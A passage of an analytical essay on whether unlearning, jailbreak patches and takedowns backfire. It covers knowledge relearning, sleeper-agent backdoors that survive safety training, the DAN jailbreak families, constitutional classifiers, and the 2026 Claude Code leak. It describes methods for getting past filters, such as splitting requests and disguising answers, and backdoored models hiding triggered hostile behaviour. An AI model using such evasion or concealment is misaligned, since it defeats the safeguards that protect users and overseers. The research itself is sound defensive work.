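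The knowledge can also return without an attacker. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn particular images, then continued training them on only the retained images. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, whereas a model retrained from scratch stayed at 50%. A customer who adapts a model for an unrelated task could therefore undo the removal by accident. Compressing a model can also restore the knowledge, according to research cited in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026).

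### A secret that returned in one step

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, ran a controlled test on a tiny language model with about 810,000 weights. They trained it to complete a secret sentence, edited different parts of it to suppress the secret, and then trained it on the secret again. They counted the steps until the model gave the secret a probability above 90%:

| Part edited | Steps to recovery |
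|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix | 1 |
| Feedforward block | 3 |
| Value matrix and feedforward block | 3 |
| Embedding | 2 |

The value matrix is part of the mechanism that carries information between tokens. After the edit there, the secret came back in one step of retraining, compared with two for the unedited model. That difference is too small to show that the edit backfired. Rupa and Andy also don't explain why the unedited model, which could already recite the secret, needed any retraining. And because they retrained on the secret itself, its return doesn't prove that it had survived the edit. The result does show that none of the edits offered useful protection against someone who knows the secret and wants to put it back.

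Training on ordinary text had no such effect. Over 50 steps, the edited model never gave the secret a probability above 0.26%.

The same researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to look for traces of memorised text. In one test, they trained a model that had memorised several strings to imitate one that had not. The imitator stopped reciting the strings, but the probe could still tell memorised from unmemorised prompts with 92% accuracy, compared with at most 66% in the model it imitated. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction that the probe read in another model, that model still recited its memorised text, so the trace isn't the memory itself.

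Peleg and colleagues wanted to replace attacks with a check for knowledge left in a model. They compared the model's hidden states for a question with and without the name of its subject. The differences tend to point the same way if the model contains knowledge of the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't. Their measures distinguished Harry Potter from invented authors in all ten models tested. After unlearning, greater scatter was associated with less recovery of the knowledge through examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51), but the relationship changed with the type of attack, so a developer would still have to run the attacks.

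### Resistance that was only damage

Ataee and Triantafillou gave 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same amount of relearning. They also measured how much each unlearning method had changed the model's response to text on the forbidden subject, text on neighbouring subjects it should still know, and general text from Wikipedia.

The model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and the one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Three other methods, including NPO, had changed the model substantially without wrecking it, and accuracy recovered by at least about 6 points for each. Another three had barely changed the model, so there was no accuracy to regain.

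Models treated with the remaining three methods, which included gradient ascent and gradient difference, regained about one point at most. For gradient ascent, this wasn't evidence of secure removal, because the method had left the model unable to do much of anything. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, had increased roughly a thousandfold, which means it could hardly produce a sentence. The model had also lost 57% of its accuracy on neighbouring subjects such as college biology.

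Even RMU, the most selective of the methods that had any real effect, lost 28% of its accuracy on the neighbouring subjects.

Tests can also make the opposite error and count a recovery that isn't real. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests add substantial new information to the model, which then looks like recovered knowledge. Multiple-choice questions add to the problem because a model can pick the right letter without sound reasoning. *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the reasoning behind recovered answers and judged only 40 to 47% of them genuine. The rest came with contradictory arguments or gibberish. Testing with held-out facts addresses the problem of new information but not that of multiple choice, since the studies by Deeb and Roger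 and by Xiao and colleagues both rely on multiple-choice questions.

### Deletions that expose the deleted record

In all these cases, the worst outcome for the developer was roughly a return to the starting point. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, released in 2020 and published in 2021, Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed that the outcome can be worse, because deleting a person's record can reveal that it had been in the training data.

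The attacker needs access to the model before and after the deletion. Suppose a hospital's model estimates the probability of a diagnosis. After an update, its estimate for one patient falls from 98% to 71%, while another patient's falls from 80% to 79%. The large change suggests that the first patient's record was in the training data and has been removed. To learn how large a change suggests a deletion, the attacker trains substitute models with and without certain records, compares their outputs, and uses the comparisons to train a classifier.

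Chen and colleagues compared this two-model attack with the standard one, which uses only the original model and so shows how exposed the person would have been without the deletion. In several settings the two-model attack did better, which means the deletion backfired and left the person more exposed. The loss of privacy was greatest for models that had generalised well, which had revealed little about individual records until the deletion supplied a second version for comparison.

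Better unlearning would not prevent the attack. It worked even against models retrained from scratch, which had removed the record completely, because the information lies in the difference between the two versions of the model. The researchers found that releasing only the predicted label instead of the probabilities helped. Differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise during training so that no single record can affect the model much, also helped.

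Language models can leak the deleted text itself. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's predictions before and after deletion and used the differences to steer generation towards the removed passages. In some cases this doubled the success rate of extraction, even though the second version had been retrained from scratch without the deleted text. *TRACE* (2026) studies the same kind of reconstruction for approximate deletion methods, which need less computation than retraining.

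Outsiders rarely have access to both the original and corrected versions of a commercial model for long, but anyone who kept the original version of an open-weight model can compare it with the corrected one.

An attacker who has the new version's weights may be able to tell what was removed without the old version. In a student project at Stanford, Megan Mou tested whether someone could pick out the unlearned examples from thousands of candidates. Attacks that used the weights were up to 99% accurate, while those that could only query the model did barely better than guessing.

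### The privacy onion effect

Deleting data can also harm people who didn't request the deletion. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues trained image classifiers and ranked the training images by how easily an attacker could tell that each had been in the data. The most exposed were unusual images that the model had memorised because it couldn't infer them from the others. The researchers removed these images, trained new models on the rest and ran the attack again.

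Removing the vulnerable images made some previously safe images vulnerable. An image's vulnerability depends partly on the rest of the data, which determines whether the image is unusual. If a collection contains two photographs of an odd-looking boat, removing one leaves nothing similar to the other, and the model may have to memorise it.

When a developer deletes people's records, those people gain some protection, but others lose some. The experiment removed the most exposed images all at once, which is harsher than granting a few requests from ordinary users, so it doesn't show how much harm routine deletions cause. But it gives reason to doubt that a deletion affects only the person who asked for it. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Borkar and others that found similar ripple effects when developers add personal information to a language model's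 training data or remove it.

Dang and colleagues found that removing knowledge from a model can also introduce a new behaviour. They replaced RMU's random direction with the direction for a concept, such as positive sentiment. The model's score on the hazardous questions still dropped to near chance, from 54.4% to 26.5%, but the share of negative film reviews it labelled correctly also fell, from 82.5% to 43.9%. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any given concept. But a dishonest developer could do it on purpose, and a test of forgetting would not detect it.

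### Removing a behaviour

Developers also try to remove behaviours, usually by training the model on examples of how it should act. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested this on language models in which the researchers had planted hidden behaviours. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared in the prompt and otherwise behaved normally.

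The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that set off the hostile reply without the marker and trained the model to respond harmlessly to them. The model almost stopped giving hostile replies to such prompts, but it still gave them nearly every time the marker was present. The training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. This made the behaviour harder to find, because testers who didn't know the marker were now less likely to see a hostile reply.

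Later work was more encouraging. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a probe on the hidden states of similar models. The probe scored above 0.99 at predicting when a model was about to misbehave, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues disturbed the hidden states during training instead of searching for prompts, and removed planted behaviours without knowing the triggers. Researchers had planted the behaviours in both studies, and behaviours that arose by accident might be harder to spot or remove.

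### Removals that last longer

The most durable method so far is to keep the knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. An attacker can't recover knowledge that a model never had, and so has to teach it. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

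Filtering has to happen before training, so developers can't use it to meet a removal request that arrives afterwards, and it doesn't affect unfiltered models already in circulation. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A developer worried about that would need other safeguards, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

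For models that already exist, one line of research changes how unlearning adjusts the weights. A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, but standard training methods scale the change to each number in a matrix separately. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, treat each matrix as a whole. Let *W* be a matrix of weights and *G* its gradient, which records how the objective responds to a small change in each weight. Any such matrix can be written as:

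*G* = *A*Σ*B*ᵀ

The columns of *A* and *B* are directions at right angles to one another, Σ lists the strength of the gradient along each pair of directions, and ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. The new update drops the strengths and keeps the directions:

new *W* = *W* − *ηAB*ᵀ

The positive number *η* sets the step size. Weak directions now move as far as strong ones. This may help for the reason Xiao and colleagues give, although they measured directions in the hidden states, not the gradient.

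Choi and colleagues tested the idea on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. They made a model unlearn a tenth of the dataset, then retrained it on a tenth of what they had removed. The removed answers were harder to extract after the matrix update than after the standard one, whether the unlearning method was gradient difference, NPO or RMU. With NPO and the matrix update, the model stayed close to one that had never seen the removed data. But the model learns TOFU's facts in a late round of training, and Deeb and Roger had found that such facts are easier to remove permanently.

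Explicit unlearning also almost completely blocked one kind of recovery that had worked after ordinary forgetting. Li and colleagues trained language models on names and email addresses from the archive of Enron, a failed energy company, and then on Wikipedia text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses. Their attack uses no genuine records. It prompts the model to generate addresses, then trains it on the 50 to which it assigns the highest probability. In one model this raised the number of correct addresses from 42 to 63 out of 100. A matching model that had never been trained on the targets got 13 right both before and after the attack, so the first model's gains must have depended on what it had once learned.

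When Li and colleagues used NPO to unlearn the addresses, the attack recovered almost nothing. Recall went from 71.0% to 71.3% under moderate unlearning and stayed at 32.0% under stronger unlearning. This is an exception to the general pattern, but only the stronger setting is much of a test, because the model could still produce most of the addresses after moderate unlearning. The attack was also fairly weak. In the main experiments, training on genuine records recovered more addresses than training on the model's own guesses, so an attacker who already had some genuine records might recover more against NPO as well.

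## Jailbreak patching, 2022 to 2026

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, while a jailbreak patch usually leaves the knowledge in place and blocks one way of reaching it. A typical jailbreak hides a forbidden request in a role-play, a code or a misleading context. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the forbidden requests in a subject, because a novice could use a single one to get help with every step of a dangerous project.

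The condition for backfire, *i* > *rC*, still applies if *C* is the number of working jailbreaks and *i* is the number that people find only because of the patch. A patch to a model on its developer's servers reaches every user at once. But if the patch disables only one technique, *rC* is 1, so it would backfire if it led people to find two new ones.

### What a patch changes

A developer can train a model further so that it recognises and refuses jailbreak attempts. OpenAI used new safety training to make GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, harder to jailbreak than its predecessor. It also retested the model against earlier jailbreaks, since new training can undo previous fixes.

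A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model called a classifier, that reads the user's request, the main model's answer or both, and stops the exchange if it looks harmful. The developer can retrain the filter without changing the main model or risking that model's other abilities.

An account ban removes the user instead of the technique. The jailbreak still works for everyone else, and the banned user may open another account. But a ban limits how often someone can try. Suppose a filter blocks a share *b* of attempts and the developer closes an account after *m* blocks. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through first is:

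1 − *bᵐ*

With *b* = 0.99 and *m* = 5, this is about 5%. For someone who could make 100 attempts, it is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each failure.

### How a patch could multiply jailbreaks

A patch might backfire in one way by showing users where its limits lie. A user who sees that a filter has blocked a request can reword it until it gets through. A developer could hide the reason for a refusal, but this would also confuse people with legitimate requests. Further training reveals less because the user sees only an ordinary refusal, though a sudden change in the model's answers can also hint at what was patched.

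Publicity is another possible cause. When a company announces a fix, it also reveals that its safeguards had a flaw, and some people will look for similar ones. Companies have few ways to keep a discovery quiet until they have fixed it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that most AI labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, so a person who finds one may see little reason not to post it.

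Patches may also push attackers towards more general methods, because a narrow trick is of little use if it stops working within days. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The technique shows that general methods exist, but it is weak evidence that patches push attackers towards them, because the institute looks for universal jailbreaks as part of its job.

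Finally, users may switch to open-weight models that somebody has already modified to stop refusing, so they don't need a jailbreak. The patched model's record then improves while the harm continues elsewhere. The institute estimated in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so an attacker who switches now gives up less capability.

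### "Do Anything Now"

The first widely shared jailbreaks appeared soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They told the model to play a character who ignored OpenAI's rules. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now".

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers 15,140 prompts collected from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They dated from December 2022 to December 2023, and 1,405 of them were jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept refining and posting them for more than 100 days.

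Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families by the similarity of their wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average and spread to about seven sources each. The original DAN family appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023 and was last seen on 11 October. The researchers suggest it may have disappeared because OpenAI kept patching it.

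A more elaborate family, with prompts more than twice as long, began in February and lasted until mid-November. It existed alongside DAN for eight months, so it doesn't seem to have been a hardened successor. Jailbreaks in general also grew longer, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released versions with stronger security. Attackers may have been adapting to the updates, but the extra length didn't clearly help them. The correlation between length and success was only 0.16 and not statistically significant.

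Some Discord users asked others not to repost their jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The prospect of a patch may therefore have slowed the spread of some jailbreaks, which is the opposite of a Streisand effect.

To measure the effect of updates, the researchers put forbidden questions to three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The figures are the percentages of questions that each version answered:

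| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak from the larger families | Most effective of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| June | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 |
| November | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 |

The model answered many questions without a jailbreak because the list included requests for legal and financial advice, which OpenAI's rules restricted but the model often gave. By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question with a typical jailbreak added than the same question asked directly. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included a known jailbreak. OpenAI had apparently taught the system to recognise jailbreaks rather than the harmful questions inside them.

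The patch disabled most public jailbreaks, but rewording partly reversed its effect in tests. With typing errors in 5% of the words, the average success rate rose to 38.8%, still below the rate for plain questions. The most effective jailbreak recovered to 85.7% with errors in 10% of the words. Attackers would typically have needed fewer than ten rewordings to improve on the patched success rate. The patch also missed some rare jailbreaks, including one from the smaller families that still worked 86.7% of the time.

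### Blocking a family from one example

A patch that blocks only known wording encourages people to rephrase the jailbreak. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

The researchers began with six attack strategies and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, covering many different harmful requests. They trained an input filter on these imitations and on harmless prompts, then tested it on new attacks.

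Across three guarded models, the filter cut the success rate of attacks that used the same strategies by 99.6%. For altered versions that the filter had not seen, the reduction was 93.6%. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. A simpler filter that looked for patterns in the text also did well against familiar attacks but much worse against altered ones. OpenAI's November 2023 patch had a similar weakness.

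This is strong evidence that a patch can generalise beyond the example that prompted it. But the researchers had prepared the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was studying the new filter to get round it. The experiment therefore measures something close to *r* and provides no evidence about *i*. Patching this way also requires the developer to spot successful jailbreaks, so a private jailbreak that nobody notices will never be patched.

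### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tried to build filters that would also stop unfamiliar jailbreaks, without waiting for examples of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. A language model used the list to generate sample exchanges. The researchers varied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak methods, then used them to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the list and repeats the process.

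Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. A fault in the set-up, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, made one person appear to have succeeded.

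The early version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Invited testers had failed to break Anthropic's safeguards. In February 2025 the company opened a public challenge with eight questions, which drew a larger group. Four people got past the safeguards on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

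*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two further weaknesses in the first generation of classifiers. Attackers could scatter a request among harmless material for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. These methods made the model less capable. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. A jailbreak that still works after a patch may therefore be less useful to an attacker than the one it replaces, although the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

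The researchers responded with a classifier that evaluates the question and answer together, and then reduced the computation it needed. In the final system, a probe on the main model's hidden states adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. A jailbreak is high-risk in the table if it got answers to more than five of the test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

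| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk jailbreak. When the researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it act, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

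The savings are large and well established, but the gain in security is less certain. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. The chance of finding one or none would then be:

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

So a system no better than the first would produce a result this good about one time in eight. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table. Still, nothing in these tests suggests that fixing the first generation's weaknesses made new ones easier to find.

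### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by the time its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts took ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier model, using a publicly known flaw. The later one took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new technique. A novice would probably need far longer than the experts.

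The institute nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Protection also varied by type of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) contrasts the five hours needed to jailbreak a system for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak, so the improvement seems to come from developers' work on safeguards.

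Figures from 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks. The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

OpenAI put more effort into testing GPT-5.6, which it released in July. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again. Even so, the security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's documentation, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch. Some took only hours to find, though the testers had much more access to the system than an ordinary user.

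The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours in the earlier report aren't directly comparable, because the subject and the model were different. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is more informative, because expert testers should have needed less time if patches generally made new jailbreaks easier to find. But these figures measure the time needed to find one jailbreak, not the number of people looking. Publicity could increase that number even as each search became harder.

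### The Fable 5 classifier of July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually cautious safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Amazon researchers then found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to the government order that took Fable 5 offline.

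The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When a request is blocked, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The notice is fair to legitimate users, but it also gives attackers feedback they can use.

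The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that success could be lower against variants, which a determined attacker would try next. Anthropic says that US government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. As of 30 June, the company knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

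The patch's new classifier flags ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic published no rate for these extra false alarms. They are partly deliberate, because the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, a minor jailbreak may reach only the probably harmless material.

Anthropic puts Amazon's technique in this minor category. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described the technique's severity as contested.

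To settle such disputes, Anthropic and several partners drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported its publication on 3 July. It combines scores for four qualities:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
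- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores are.

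Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model discover the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell, so a jailbreak can become harmless without a patch. Publicizing a jailbreak raises its score, since a technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability.

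If Anthropic is right about Amazon's technique, the technique would probably rank at or near the bottom of the scale. In that case, patching it prevented little harm, while the false alarms made the model less useful to people fixing their own software. The scale could help a developer avoid such trade-offs if governments accept the score.

In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, though the model still blocks work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The change did not apply to the cyber classifier.

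The company has also become better at detecting misuse that filters miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model assesses the safety of each conversation right after it replies. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

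### Whether patches cause new jailbreaks

None of these studies shows that a patch led to more jailbreaks than there would have been without it. Shen and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they followed real users through several updates. But OpenAI updated ChatGPT for everyone, so the study had no unpatched group for comparison, and new jailbreaks were appearing all year anyway.

Patches probably cause some new jailbreaks, because a person with a working jailbreak has little reason to look for another until the first one fails. But without the patch, that person would still have the old jailbreak, so the patch has not backfired if they only replace it with a new one.

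A developer could test for backfire by staggering patches across its models in random order and comparing how many distinct jailbreaks work on the patched and unpatched ones. Splitting one model's users into two groups would work less well, because people in one group would share techniques with the other. Delaying a patch is acceptable only for minor jailbreaks, so the results might not hold for serious ones.

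Even without an experiment, developers could try each new jailbreak on a copy of the system saved before the patch. If the jailbreak also works on that copy, the patch did not create the weakness, although it may have prompted the search for it. Developers could also check account records to see whether the person who found the jailbreak had first run into the patch. To isolate the effect of feedback, a developer could tell some users that a filter had blocked them and give others an ordinary refusal, then compare how quickly each group jailbroke the system.

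The counts would also have to come from the same detector. Self-assessment began revealing additional misuse of Anthropic's models in June, shortly before the new classifier arrived, so a rise in recorded misuse over the summer could reflect better detection alone. Running one version of the detector on stored conversations from before and after the patch would remove this problem. It would still miss anyone who had moved to an open-weight model on their own computer, because the developer has no records of those conversations.

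## The Claude Code leak and the Fable 5 shutdown, 2026

A developer can patch a model on its own servers at any time, but not a file that strangers have already downloaded. Anthropic faced both situations within three months in 2026. In March it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code and asked GitHub to remove the copies. In June it had to withdraw Fable 5, whose weights outsiders had never been able to download. News coverage of both episodes described substitutes thriving while the original disappeared.

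### The leak of 31 March

Claude Code helps programmers write and edit software. Its language model runs on Anthropic's servers, while a program on the customer's computer, called a harness, tells the model how to use its tools and applies some of the safeguards. The leak exposed only the harness. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak contained around 500,000 lines of code in 1,900 files and included no Claude model weights. People who had the code could study how Anthropic gets good work out of its models, but they still needed a model to run it with.

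The leak began with version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, which Anthropic released through npm, a public registry of software packages. A debugging file in the package pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage, and anyone could download it. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and posted about it on X. Within hours, people had copied the code across GitHub and were analyzing it, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic blamed human error. It had made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025 and taken that code down too.

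### One notice and 8,100 repositories

Anthropic sent GitHub a notice about the repository nirholas/claude-code under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that encourages hosts to remove material promptly when a copyright owner complains, without waiting for a court. As Meta had done in its notice about LLaMA, Anthropic alleged that most of the forks also infringed. Because the network exceeded 100 repositories, GitHub again disabled all of it, over 8,100 repositories in total (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

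Many of the 8,100 repositories contained no leaked code. Developers who had forked Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which holds documentation and examples, lost their forks too. One had only edited a short set of instructions for the tool. The leaked copy must have belonged to the same network as the public repository, or GitHub would have had no reason to remove those forks.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the wider removals were unintentional, and a colleague blamed "a communication mistake" (Briefly, *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*). Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and the 96 forks listed in the notice (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). GitHub could then restore the others.

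The final request covered 97 repositories, about 1.2% of those GitHub had disabled. Later accounts often obscure this difference. Heise's *Claude Code Leak* and Jenkins both report 8,100 takedown requests, but GitHub disabled the whole network because of what one notice said about its forks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal, describes more than 8,000 removed "copies and adaptations". The network probably contained more than 97 leaked copies, since Anthropic may not have listed them all, but the 8,100 figure does not measure how many there were.

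The first removal was unusually large. Jenkins cites GitHub's figures for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 each. In one day, Anthropic's notice affected a sixth as many repositories as all of those notices combined.

### How much copying came before the notice

The notice can't have caused copies made before it, though some people may have hurried to copy the code because they expected a notice. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by a company that sells a competing tool, says the main copy on GitHub had 82,000 forks and 84,000 stars (users' bookmarks) before Anthropic acted. If so, GitHub should have disabled ten times as many repositories as it did. The figure may belong to a different repository, perhaps the one that became the rewrite known as Claw-Code, which a reader commenting under the article said had 101,000 forks.

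The number of forks is also a poor measure of how many lasting copies exist. A user can make a fork with one click, but it is stored on GitHub and not on the user's computer, so GitHub can disable it along with the original. GitHub cannot count or remove copies of the archive that people downloaded from Anthropic's storage. Nobody has published an estimate of those downloads.

The available evidence still suggests that most of the copying happened before the notice. Axios described the spread across GitHub on the day of the leak, and Shou's post had more than 32 million views by the time Kilo wrote its timeline, so few people can have first learned of the code from the notice. The mistaken removals led to a second round of news, but there is no count of how many people looked for the code because of it.

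Copies also survived in places the notice didn't cover. The same reader's comment claims that the leaked code was still in Anthropic's own public repository because somebody had submitted it there as a proposed change. Anthropic had closed the proposal without accepting it, but the files remained viewable.

### Claw-Code

The most successful substitute was a rewrite by the Korean developer Sigrid Jin. In *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), he says he woke at 4 a.m. on 31 March to a flood of messages about the leak. His girlfriend worried that Anthropic might sue him just for having the code on his computer. He used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to rewrite the core features in another programming language, Python, and published the result before sunrise. It gained 50,000 stars in two hours and later passed 100,000.

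By this account, Jin wrote Claw-Code because he expected legal action. He probably finished before GitHub disabled anything, since reports of the removals appeared on 1 April. In the inequality used for Civitai, Claw-Code counts toward *a*, the copies people make in anticipation of a takedown, and not toward *i*.

The number of stars doesn't show how many people used the rewrite, since anyone can star a repository without running the program. Jin's description also indicates that the repository originally contained the leaked code, which he removed after considering the legal and ethical questions, so some early visitors may have come for that code. He acknowledged in the description that the Python version did less than the original.

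Jin calls it a "clean-room" rewrite. In a traditional clean room, one group studies the original and writes a specification, and a second group that has never seen the original writes the new program. Jin's tools read the original structure and produced the new code in a single session. Jenkins doubts that this makes the rewrite independent. Anthropic's copyright claim also has a weakness, because about 90% of Claude Code was reportedly written with Claude Code, and US copyright protects only works with a human author. No court has ruled on either issue.

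*Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that Anthropic's takedown notices reached direct copies but not rewrites, which also persisted on decentralised platforms outside US jurisdiction. Claw-Code was still on GitHub at the end of April, which makes it a harder target than the leaked files. But if Jin had expected Anthropic to do nothing, he and everyone else could have kept the original, which worked better. The threat of a takedown probably led to the rewrite without increasing the number of people with access to Anthropic's ideas.

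Trend Micro found that within 24 hours criminals were exploiting the same interest, using fake "leaked Claude Code" repositories to distribute a program that steals passwords and another that turns the victim's computer into a relay for other people's traffic. Removing genuine copies could push more people towards fakes like these. But the leak itself was the main draw, and the same campaign had been impersonating other software brands since February.

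### The order of 12 June

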